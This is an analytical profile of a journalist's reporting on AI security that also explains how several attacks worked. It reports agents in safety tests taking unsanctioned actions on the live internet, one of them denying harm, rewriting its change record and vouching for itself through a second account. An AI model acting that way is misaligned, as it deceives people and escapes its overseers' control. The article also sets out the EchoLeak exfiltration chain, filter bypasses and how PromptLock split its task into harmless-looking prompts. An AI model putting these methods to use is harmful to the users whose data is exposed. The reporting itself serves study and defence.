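# Ravie Lakshmanan's reporting on AI vulnerabilities and AI-enabled cybercrime

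## Ravie Lakshmanan, The Hacker News and where his AI stories come from

Ravie Lakshmanan covers computer security for The Hacker News, a trade news site unrelated to Hacker News, the discussion forum of the start-up investor Y Combinator. His AI stories cover flaws in AI products that attackers can exploit, and the use of AI products by criminals and state-backed hackers. The site has covered WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals; EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant; PromptLock, a supposed AI ransomware; and reports by Anthropic and Google on how hackers misuse their models.

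Reporters discover very little of this themselves. A security company, an AI developer or a government agency publishes a finding, and The Hacker News reports it, usually within days. What readers learn therefore depends a good deal on who made the finding and how closely the reporter kept to it.

### Career and stated interests

On his own website, Lakshmanan lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Amrita School of Engineering and a dual master's degree in journalism and computer science from Columbia University. He wrote software for Infosys, an Indian IT services company, and for the investment bank Goldman Sachs. After graduating, he covered financial technology, cryptocurrencies and wealth management for the trade publication Financial Planning, and he built news products as an engineer at the Indian news site Scroll.in. He describes himself as currently a senior analyst and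 disinformation researcher at a company called Logically, where he works from openly available sources, and says he also covers cybersecurity and privacy for The Hacker News. The page is undated, so this description may be several years old.

His portfolio includes a spam filter, an image classifier, a neural network that summarises news articles, and an analysis of bots and troll accounts on Twitter. The first three are student-sized exercises, but they mean he has trained models himself.

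In 2019 Lakshmanan was writing for The Next Web, a technology news site. The site's *All Articles By Ravie Lakshmanan* page includes a headline about fraudsters who used a deepfake (synthetic audio or video that imitates a real person) to mimic a chief executive's voice and get a manager to transfer $243,000. He was reporting on AI-enabled crime three years before ChatGPT came out.

Lakshmanan lists "algorithmic accountability and fairness in intelligent systems" among his interests, which roughly means who is responsible for the decisions software makes about people and whether those decisions treat people alike. One item in his portfolio, on recruiting platforms, covers this subject, but his recent bylined stories on AI are about attacks.

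### Three signed stories and the vocabulary of the beat

Three stories that Lakshmanan wrote between September and December 2026 use much of the shorthand of security reporting. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that produces text or code in answer to a prompt. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can act (read mail, run code, browse) as well as answer. A threat actor is the person or group behind an attack.

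In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), Lakshmanan reported that someone had used an AI agent to attack the AI company Perplexity for two weeks without getting in. The agent was looking for credentials, the keys and tokens that give programs access to cloud services. It sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes and created a new account each time Perplexity's limits slowed one down. In total, it used more than 40 throwaway accounts and about 290 proxies, so no single account showed the extent of the probing.

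It also tried server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a company's server to fetch an address that outsiders cannot reach. On Amazon's cloud, one such address provides credentials. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that when the company's filter blocked internal addresses, the agent rewrote them in hexadecimal and decimal form. It then tried redirects, followed by domain names that pointed to a harmless address during the check and an internal one a moment later. Perplexity's software checks the address when it connects, and every attempt failed.

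Investigators then found the attacker's server unsecured, with more than 10,000 files on it and work in progress against two other companies. The agent ran on CAIRN, an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The account comes from Perplexity, which credited its own agent product with raising the first alarm, a detail that has some advertising value for the company.

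Two more terms describe attacks on the model itself. Prompt injection hides instructions in content that a model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a prompt injection with the opposite aim to a jailbreak, because it tries to make the model refuse. UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, attacked a target in Ukraine with a malicious script containing a comment that asks for help with a nuclear weapon. The comment doesn't affect how the script runs, but an LLM that a defender has asked to analyse the script reads it. The hackers want the LLM to refuse the request and stop before it reaches the harmful code.

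ESET, a Slovak security company, published the finding in a series of X posts. Lakshmanan compared it with a June 2026 case in which Python packages contained fake instructions for biological and nuclear weapons, and he quoted the security company Socket on the method's limits. Socket said the method works on scanners that feed the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted data. That caveat matters more than the nuclear weapon in the headline because defenders can use it to identify what to fix.

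ESET and Socket are vendors, companies that sell security products and often publish the research that news stories draw on. CrowdStrike, another vendor, was the source for The Hacker News' *Claimed Bug Bounty Hunter Likely Used LLM to Build PhantomRaven npm Stealer* (2026). PhantomRaven is malware that steals developers' passwords and keys. It spread by a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants malicious code in a component that other programmers install. The components were packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Some of the package names were misspellings of real ones, and others were the kind that AI coding tools make up by mistake. The packages looked clean because the harmful code sat on an outside server and arrived only during installation.

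The person behind it claims to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, from at least nine organisations. CrowdStrike had not seen the stolen data for sale and concluded that the hacker probably breaks into companies to claim these rewards.

CrowdStrike judged "with high confidence" that an LLM had likely written the code, citing wordy comments, leftover placeholder code and a statistical analysis of the text. Lakshmanan kept the word "likely" and quoted CrowdStrike's reasons. Near the end, he added his own comment that the case "once again highlights" how threat actors increasingly use LLMs to save time and effort. Those reasons concern how one program was written and do not measure any savings. Interviews with Lakshmanan about AI are hard to find, so comments like this one and his choice of stories are almost the only evidence of his views. They suggest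 that he treats the growth of AI-enabled crime as settled and does not argue for it, though three stories are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Stories about flaws also use some standard terms. A CVE number is a flaw's entry in a public catalogue, and a CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's makers have a fix. A proof of concept demonstrates that an attack works, whereas an attack "in the wild" has hit real targets. The Hacker News' *artificial intelligence* page has one story of each kind from 21 November 2026. In the first, the security firm NebuSec showed in a laboratory that one malicious web page could extract private chats from Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, and said Meta's team had since fixed the weaknesses. In the second, Amazon reported that suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents to find a zero-day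 in MONAI Label, a server for labelling medical scans, and had taken full control of a university's machine.

The flaw in MONAI Label, which scored 9.8, is simple. The server took a file name from any caller, added it to the path of its storage folder and wrote the file without checking that the resulting path was still inside that folder. In June 2026, The Hacker News covered the same kind of flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Neither flaw involves a model, and much of what the site files under AI security is ordinary web security in software that serves AI.

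### The Hacker News as a business

The Hacker News calls itself the "#1 Trusted Cybersecurity News Platform" and claimed more than 5.8 million followers in December 2026. It writes for security professionals and assumes they know what a path traversal is. It sells advertising to companies that want to reach those readers, and it offers webinars, awards and free e-books. Banners run above the headlines, and boxes from sponsors such as Wiz, Kaseya and Reco appear among the news items on the topic pages.

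Vendors also supply whole articles, which are credited to the publication instead of a named writer. The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026) opens with "We tell customers three things about securing AI agents", and the "we" is Token Security, which sells identity controls for such agents. The article is a company's account of its own product, but it has some substance. It explains that an agent working inside a user's browser session looks exactly like the user to the server, and it reviews the draft standards that might change this.

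The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) opens by reporting that only about 282 of roughly 1,280 outside products with built-in AI sat behind the company login system in the organisations studied. The picture at the top links to Reco, whose sponsor box on the site offers a tool for finding agents with excessive permissions. On a topic page, both articles appear in the same list and format as the reporting, though neither is news or written by Lakshmanan.

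Readers should know that some of The Hacker News's sources also advertise on the site. Wiz, a cloud security vendor, buys promotion there and also made one of the best-known AI security findings of 2025, an open database at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Nothing suggests that Wiz's promotion paid for coverage of the finding, which was newsworthy in its own right.

Only stories that show Lakshmanan's byline can safely be attributed to him, because several people write for The Hacker News. The site's topic pages and its *AI* page show each story's headline, date and subject, but not its writer. Even stories with his byline list "The Hacker News" as the author in the metadata that search engines and other sites read, so his name can easily be lost when a story appears elsewhere.

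Vendors like to display the coverage. Silent Push, which sells threat-hunting software, keeps a page under Lakshmanan's name with ten stories from March to May 2025, filed as "News". Only two of the ten headlines mention AI, both from weekly round-ups. The others are about subjects such as sanctions, phishing and North Korean hackers. Silent Push presumably chose stories in which it had an interest, so the list is not a fair sample of his output, but it does show that AI was one of many subjects he covered.

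### From finding to story

The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) is a clear example of a news story based on a vendor's research. LLMjacking means using stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the account owner's expense. The vendor Sysdig coined the word after observing one such attack. The intruders broke into a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and stole its Amazon cloud credentials. A script then checked which AI services each set of credentials could access, without sending a real prompt. Another tool would have let the thieves resell access without revealing the credentials to buyers. According to The Hacker News (2024), Sysdig estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, which assumes heavy use.

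The story quotes a Sysdig researcher, Alessandro Brucato, as "saying" how the intruders got in. The same words appear in Sysdig's written account, so the reporter was quoting a document, not a conversation. SC Media's *New attack method called 'LLMjacking' reported* then summarised The Hacker News story, so all three accounts rest on one company's observation.

In 2024 a script checked keys that people had stolen, but by 2026 AI agents were stealing keys themselves. That November, The Hacker News covered a campaign that Amazon had caught with decoy servers. The agents searched the internet for badly secured AI software and took the keys stored inside. According to the agents' own records, which Amazon said it could not verify, stolen keys were then used to run the models that looked for more keys. Like those agents, the agent that attacked Perplexity sought access to two of the newest models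 through Amazon's cloud.

Some stories begin with material that companies share directly with The Hacker News. Google shared its November 2026 threat report, a published account of attacks or misuse it had detected. In July 2025 Darktrace, another vendor, shared its findings on fake AI and gaming firms that trick people into installing malware and then drain their cryptocurrency. The reporters also sometimes question companies themselves. When Android users noticed a new Google app called SafetyCore in February 2025, The Hacker News asked Google about it and printed the company's answer that the app classifies content on the phone, and only when another app requests it.

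Coverage of the DeepSeek database illustrates how wording can pass from a source into a news story. Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open the database and take full control of it, and that it held over a million lines of logs with chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz got in touch. The Hacker News ran the story on 30 January 2025. It wrote in its opening, as reproduced in Vumetric's *DeepSeek AI Database Exposed* (2025), that attackers "could have" got at the data, but used the stronger word "leaked" for the keys in its headline, although exposure alone doesn't mean that anyone took them. Wiz had already described the database as "leaking" information in its own title.

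### The range of the coverage

The twelve stories below run from 2024 to the end of 2026. Three carry Lakshmanan's byline, and the other nine are credited to The Hacker News.

| Date | Subject | Credit | Who made the finding | Outside support or comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2024 | Thieves run LLMs on stolen cloud accounts | The Hacker News | Sysdig (vendor) | None |
| 28 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek limits sign-ups, citing attacks | The Hacker News | DeepSeek (AI company) | Comment from KnowBe4, a vendor |
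| 30 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek leaves a database open | The Hacker News, via Vumetric | Wiz (vendor) | DeepSeek secured the database |
| 28 Jun 2025 | Facebook asks to upload users' photos for AI suggestions | The Hacker News | TechCrunch (news outlet) | Meta's own notice and terms |
| 10 Jul 2025 | Fake AI and gaming firms spread malware | The Hacker News | Darktrace (vendor) | Cado Security, which Darktrace bought, on an earlier wave |
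| 6 Jun 2026 | AI agent finds 21 flaws in FFmpeg | The Hacker News | depthfirst (vendor) | A test input reproduces each flaw |
| 10 Jun 2026 | Attackers exploit Langflow | The Hacker News | VulnCheck (vendor) | Tenable, the vendor that found the flaw |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Hackers plant text in malware to stop AI analysis | Lakshmanan, The Hacker News | ESET (vendor) | Socket and Endor Labs, vendors, on earlier cases |
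| 18 Sep 2026 | Hacker probably wrote malware with an LLM | Lakshmanan, The Hacker News | CrowdStrike (vendor) | None on the use of an LLM |
| 21 Nov 2026 | AI agents find and exploit a flaw in MONAI Label | The Hacker News | Amazon (cloud company) | The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited |
| 23 Nov 2026 | AI-assisted attacks cause false payments in India | The Hacker News | CERT-In (government) | None known |
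| 3 Dec 2026 | AI agent attacks Perplexity | Lakshmanan, The Hacker News | Perplexity (AI company) | Google had reported hackers using the same tool |

Security vendors made seven of the twelve findings, AI companies made two, and Amazon, a government agency and a news outlet made one each. None came from academics. The selection illustrates the range of coverage and leans towards late 2026, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the site's usual sources.

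When these stories have outside support, it mostly comes from the same industry. KnowBe4's comment on the DeepSeek attack was a guess at the motive, perhaps extortion. The FFmpeg story is easier to verify. The start-up depthfirst had its agent read about 1.5 million lines of FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video, at a cost the company put at around $1,000. Each of the 21 flaws came with an input that triggers it, so other people can check the result without trusting the company. The Hacker News distinguished this from another story of the same week, Google's record 429 security fixes in one version of Chrome. AI had not found those flaws, though Google had overhauled its bug bounty programme to cope with a flood of AI-generated reports.

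The industrial security company Dragos used a similarly reliable method for a finding from November 2026. It sent about two million prompts to companies that run AI models for others, and included unique links and credentials that nobody had reason to use. When someone used them, Dragos knew that the prompts had been stolen, and it traced the thefts to three providers that had noticed nothing for months. OpenRouter, which had been passing customers' requests to those providers, dropped all three.

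CrowdStrike's judgement on PhantomRaven is different because no test input can show whether an LLM wrote a piece of code. Analysts have to infer that from style and statistics, and the hacker has every reason to keep quiet.

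## EchoLeak and the reporting of flaws in AI assistants

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could steal a company's private data by sending an employee one email, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. The Israeli company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it before Aim made it public on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

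The Hacker News published *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) the next day. Reddy and Gujral (2025) list "Lakshmanan, R." as the story's author in *EchoLeak*, a case study published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). This is good but second-hand evidence that he wrote it.

### How the attack worked

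When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches their mailbox, files and chats and adds the most relevant passages to the language model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The mailbox also contains emails from strangers, so a stranger's words can end up in the prompt next to confidential documents.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's own account. The email contained instructions for the model, but it read like a note to the employee and never mentioned AI. It got past Microsoft's classifier, a program that looks for prompt injection. To make Copilot likely to retrieve the email, Aim made it very long and presented each part as a guide to a common office subject, such as leave or the induction of new staff. A question about any of these could bring the instructions into the prompt.

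The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the full address in the server's log, including any data added to the end. If the address is supposed to lead to an image, the browser requests it as soon as the answer appears, so the user doesn't need to click.

Two more defences should have stopped this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft Teams, where Aim found a service that would fetch any address on request. The browser requested the image through Teams, which passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server. The email also included an instruction to its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot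 didn't name it as a source.

The employee still had to ask Copilot a question before it would retrieve the email. The Hacker News (2025) listed this step, despite the words "Without User Interaction" in its headline. Goldman (2025), who had advance access to the research for Fortune, omitted the step in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. She wrote that Copilot scans email in the background and follows the instructions when it reads them, which makes the attack sound easier than it was.

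### What the story kept and what it lost

The second paragraph of The Hacker News's story gave Copilot's customers the information they most needed: Microsoft had fixed the flaw, they didn't have to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The paragraph doesn't make clear who said there was no evidence. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* attributed the statement to Microsoft, which runs the service and is best placed to know, but also has an interest in saying that no one exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral later cited Lakshmanan's story as their source for Microsoft's assurance.

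The story called the technique "novel" but did not repeat Aim's claim that this was the first known zero-click flaw in an AI product. Fortune and the title of the AAAI case study did repeat it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described the technique as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The news story was also more careful than Reddy and Gujral's paper, which calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. The product was real, but Aim's researchers carried out the attack as a proof of concept, and there are no known victims.

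Lakshmanan's article was weaker on how the attack worked. It doesn't mention the classifier, the link filter or the list of approved image sites, although the site's readers defend such systems for a living and would want to know which protections failed. It says the data left "via Microsoft Teams and SharePoint URLs", as if the two were equivalent. Ravia explains that the SharePoint route worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, so Aim kept looking and found the Teams route, which needed no click.

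One sentence in the story reverses cause and effect. It describes EchoLeak as an "LLM Scope Violation", Aim's term for an outsider's instructions making a model use private data without the user's consent. It then says this "paves the way for indirect prompt injection", meaning injection through material that a model retrieves. The injection comes first and causes the misuse of private data. The definition in the next paragraph gives the correct order.

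The Hacker News also left out that the repair took five months, which Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman was "on the (very) high side". Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May, and it took time to reach the right teams and explain the flaw to them. Anyone deciding how far to trust Copilot would learn more from this than from Aim's warning about "extortion attacks", which The Hacker News did quote. Aim sells protection against such attacks and ends its own account by promoting its product, though The Hacker News left out the promotion.

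### Why the weakness recurs

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one run of text, and it can't reliably distinguish who wrote which part. Willison compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs that input as code. Programmers can check database input against a strict format, but Reddy and Gujral point out that this doesn't work for ordinary language, which has no fixed format.

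Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that can access private data, takes in text from attackers and can send data out. Any product that combines all three will have the same problem, so a company can protect users by removing one of them, even if the model remains easy to fool.

He also doubted that "LLM Scope Violation" needed a name. Aim argued that narrow categories lead to better defences. For example, once programmers had singled out one kind of memory error, the stack overflow, they could build a specific check for it. That is a fair point about memory errors, but Aim described no comparable check for language models and said only that it had developed "real-time guardrails".

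The Hacker News came close to explaining the underlying problem when it wrote that Copilot combines content from Outlook and SharePoint "without isolating trust boundaries". However, it presented this as Copilot's default behaviour, so a reader could easily conclude that Microsoft's fix had solved the problem. Gruss told Fortune that a lasting solution would need either a redesign that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, or added controls around each agent.

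Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling text from outside, or keeping strangers' emails out of answers about internal projects. The second measure would have stopped EchoLeak, but Copilot would also ignore some emails its user wants it to read. They compared defences only in theory, without running experiments, although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests".

### Tool connections

More than half of The Hacker News's EchoLeak story covers other findings, all about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants use outside tools and data. Each tool comes with a description that tells the model how to use it, and researchers already knew that an attacker could hide instructions there. The security company CyberArk showed that every other part of a tool's specification could hold malicious instructions too. A tool with a harmless description could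 also return a fake error message that tricks the model into fetching a secret key to fix the supposed fault.

Invariant Labs, another security firm, had found a similar problem in the connection between AI agents and GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone can post a bug report on a public project. If a developer asked an agent to look through the reports and one contained hidden instructions, the agent could leak the developer's private code. This time The Hacker News explained why a patch would not be enough, calling the problem a "fundamental architectural issue" that GitHub could not fix alone. It advised users to give an agent access only to the projects it needs.

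The last finding, from the security firm Straiker, is an attack that uses DNS rebinding, which the agent also tried against Perplexity, and doesn't depend on a model. A malicious website switches the address behind its domain name to reach machines on a visitor's network through the visitor's browser. Those machines may include an MCP server.

The Hacker News linked these findings to EchoLeak with the phrases "The disclosure comes as" and "That's not all". Readers had to work out that EchoLeak and the GitHub problem were examples of the same weakness, that Microsoft had fixed one, and that GitHub could not fix the other by itself.

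### The same weakness in 2026

The Hacker News continued to cover flaws in AI assistants in 2026, though its topic pages don't show which of these stories Lakshmanan wrote. On 29 May The Hacker News (2026) covered ChatGPhish, a flaw that the security company Permiso found in ChatGPT. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, ChatGPT could include live links and images from that page in its own answer, and it fetched the images automatically. EchoLeak had also used automatic image loading a year earlier. The Hacker News called the attack scenario "hypothetical".

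Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti said in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that this was "not fundamentally a model problem". He assumes that planted text can influence a model and asks what the surrounding software does next. This fits Willison's argument and is fairly encouraging, because a company can change how it displays links without waiting for a better model.

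OpenAI has tried to improve the model itself. According to The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* page, the company disclosed in July that it had built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again until it reaches a goal, such as getting the target to upload private data. OpenAI said its earlier models were "highly vulnerable" to these attacks and that training against them had made GPT-5.6 much more robust. The evidence comes from what the story presents as OpenAI's internal testing, and resistance to GPT-Red doesn't prove resistance to other attackers.

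A story two weeks later covered Håkon Måløy's demonstration that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the instructions into the new file, which could then affect the next one. Microsoft first blocked his wording and then moved Copilot to GPT-5.5. Måløy said a modified version worked on GPT-5.6 the next day. The Hacker News made clear that the attack was a proof of concept and required a user to draft or edit with the malicious document.

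Microsoft's connection between agents and Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects, had a narrower fault. Microsoft had guarded some of the connection's tools against prompt injection but, as with Copilot's link filter, had missed one route, the tool that returned descriptions of proposed code changes. An attacker could hide a comment in a description, where an agent would read it but a human reviewer would not see it. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that in June 2026 a researcher from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software security guidance, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

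Most of these stories state whether anyone has used the attack outside a laboratory, which matters more than it did in 2025 because attackers now use prompt injection in practice. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covered emails written to deceive both people and their AI assistants.

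Ordinary companies also use prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes prompts that requested local data and operating instructions from visiting agents. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were a measure against abuse and that it would stop using them.

Jailbreaks get much less attention. None of the 20 most recent items on the site's prompt injection page in late 2026 is mainly about one, and a jailbreak story with Lakshmanan's byline is hard to find. The closest guide to how the site treats success rates is an August story about a prompt injection against Grok, xAI's chatbot, for which no patch was available. The security company Adversa AI had published no success rate, but it told The Hacker News which version it had tested and said that 40 per cent of 20 attempts since June had worked. About eight successes are enough to show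 that the attack is possible but too few for a precise rate.

### Models that attempt restricted actions

Some stories on The Hacker News are about alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers and users intend) rather than outside attackers. On 5 August 2026 the site reported on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute had given agents a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they break into practice systems to find hidden tokens.

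One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. When a bystander warned that the code was harmful, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and used a second account to vouch for its work. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

The headline is about that one episode, but the story also gives the totals. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The institute said that the attempts had failed and that it had found no evidence of real harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that models had "sometimes succeeded" in compromising outside systems, but it also covered a second tester, so the two accounts don't necessarily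 conflict. The exercise was a test but the project was not part of it, and The Hacker News included both facts in its headline. The usual distinction between a laboratory demonstration and a real attack is therefore little help here.

On 23 September the site covered new models from Anthropic and OpenAI under the headline "Anthropic and OpenAI Models Still Attempt Restricted Actions in Safety Tests". The article's opening is much more favorable than the headline. It quotes Anthropic calling Opus 5.5 a "major step up" and reporting its best scores yet on an automated audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated situations. Anthropic also said the model was less likely to exceed its limits and resisted prompt injection better than Opus 5.

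The story mentions that Opus 5.5 had become worse in some ways. But Anthropic built the model, designed the audit and chose how to describe the results, so these figures deserve less weight than the institute's. A lower rate of bad behaviour in simulations is also consistent with the headline, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still attempt things it has been told not to do.

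## PromptLock and the reporting of malware that uses AI

Some malware sends requests to a language model while it runs. The best-known example is PromptLock, which ESET announced in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them. The Hacker News reported the discovery the next day. A week later, ESET announced that PromptLock closely resembled a research prototype from New York University (NYU). NYU researchers confirmed that they had made PromptLock, which had no victims.

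### How PromptLock came to light

ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus products to check. Security companies search the uploads for new malware. ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) said from the start that the company had not seen the program in real attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. The tone was still alarming, and in a press release ESET (2025) called the threat "very real".

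CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* explains where the files came from. Md Raz, a doctoral student at NYU, said his team uploaded the program during its final tests, and ESET found it without knowing its origin. The researchers contacted ESET, which updated its post on 3 September, eight days after the announcement. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* puts the gap at two days, which fits ESET's date only if the two sides spoke privately first.

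ESET wrote that its findings "remain valid" and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible if the term covers a working design that nobody has used for crime, but most people who read about new ransomware will assume that criminals made it. Raz told CyberScoop that the upload was "a stroke of luck" and that coverage spread because the program "was presented as in the wild". CyberScoop wrote that ESET had claimed to have found it in the wild, although ESET had said the opposite.

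### What the program did

Ordinary ransomware arrives with its harmful code already written. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that instead contained fixed prompts in plain English. It sent them one at a time to gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI lets anyone download. The model replied with a script. The program ran it, then used a second prompt to have the model check from the output whether the script had worked. If it hadn't, the model tried again.

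The program listed the files on a computer, picked out the sensitive ones and chose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them. It then wrote a ransom note that mentioned the victim's files. Each prompt looked like a routine programming request and the model was never given the whole plan, so the team did not need a jailbreak.

The researchers chose downloadable models partly because a commercial provider could refuse the requests or suspend the account. Attackers who run the model on their own server have no provider to stop them. The smaller model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so the infected computer contacts that server instead of storing the model. News stories often confused this point by repeating ESET's word "locally". Kan (2025), in *Mysterious 'PromptLock' Ransomware Is Harnessing OpenAI's Model*, describes the model as running on the infected device. The Hacker News also used "locally"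 but later quoted ESET's correct explanation.

Raz and colleagues tested the program in 30 runs, ten each on a Windows PC, a company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. For each run, they hid ten sensitive files among ordinary ones, 200 to 500 files in all. They compared versions of the model with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

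| Result | gpt-oss:20b | gpt-oss:120b |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files identified, on average | 63% | 69% |
| Runs that read out the files' contents, by type of machine | 90–100% | 10–40% |
| Runs that stole files from the PC | 50% | 70% |
| Runs that encrypted files on the server | 80% | 90% |
| Runs that destroyed files on the controller | 90% | 100% |

The larger model did badly at reading out files because it often refused to handle private data, but its refusals did not stop the attack. In one run that the team examined closely, the model refused this step and the program still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files.

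The smaller model scored 80% for encryption, but only one of the eight runs counted as successes used code that implemented the cipher correctly. An attacker could adjust the unlocking tool to allow for most of the mistakes, but in rare cases the encryption would be weak or nobody could recover the files. Raz and colleagues concluded that encryption needs the larger model, but the samples that ESET found used the smaller one.

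The tests also began on computers that were already infected. The prototype could not spread to other machines or gain extra privileges, and NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says it won't work outside a laboratory. The team had not added advanced evasion methods either, but Raz told CyberScoop that none of the major antivirus vendors had detected it. Both models date from August 2025, so these success rates are a poor guide to what current models could do. A full run would have cost about 70 cents at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices at the time.

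The model generated different code each time, which supports ESET's warning that defenders may struggle to recognise the scripts. But the program containing the prompts does not change from run to run, and ESET published digital fingerprints for seven samples of it.

### The Hacker News story and its correction

The article's feed entry credits The Hacker News. The metadata of Lakshmanan's signed stories does the same, so the credit doesn't show whether he wrote the article.

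The Hacker News ran the story under the headline *Someone Created the First AI-Powered Ransomware Using OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b Model* (2025), and another copy from the same minute omits the first "the". Both versions leave out ESET's qualifier "known" and any reference to a proof of concept. There is no sign that the site changed the headline when it corrected the story. Other outlets were more careful. ITPro used "could be" in its headline, *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*, and Kan, writing on the day of the announcement, acknowledged in the first sentence that someone might have built the program "simply" for research.

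The Hacker News (2025) opened by calling PromptLock a "variant" and a "strain", words that suggest malware in circulation. Only the sixth paragraph says that it was "assessed to be a proof-of-concept", and it does not say who made the assessment. The first version of the article probably included this sentence, because ESET had already called PromptLock a proof of concept, and AllMind AI's *Someone Created First AI-Powered Ransomware Using OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b Model* also uses the term. The latter is an automated summary of the story that does not mention NYU's role.

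The Hacker News added an update at the end of the article on 3 September, the same day as ESET. It names the university, quotes the paper and includes Raz's remark that the alarm rested on an "erroneous belief". A dated note explains what changed. The update says that PromptLock is "actually" a proof of concept, which wrongly implies that ESET had changed its mind. The new information was who had made it.

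The site left the rest of the article as it was. The fourth paragraph still says that "it's currently not known who is behind the malware", and the update that contradicts this appears only after several paragraphs about attacks on chatbots. The article also still calls PromptLock "another sign" that AI has made life easier for cybercriminals, even unskilled ones, which it isn't, because university engineers built it. The next paragraph has better evidence, a report from Anthropic about criminals who had used Claude for extortion.

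Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported in its third paragraph that ESET judged PromptLock to be a proof of concept. It also reported, as The Hacker News did not, that the Bitcoin address in the ransom prompt traced back to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. A criminal who wanted to be paid would be unlikely to use that address. Infosecurity Magazine corrected its story two days after The Hacker News did. Both put the correction at the end, but Infosecurity Magazine gave it a separate heading and explained how the file reached VirusTotal. ESET put its own update at the top of the page, where readers are most likely to see it.

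The Hacker News deserves credit for a prompt and open correction, but it could not reach people who had read the story in its first week or who saw only a copy. TheNote's *Someone Created First AI-Powered Ransomware Using OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b Model* keeps only the headline and opening. The security company Rescana reused the headline on 28 August in its *In-Depth Analysis of the First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), which the company says it compiled from scraped public data.

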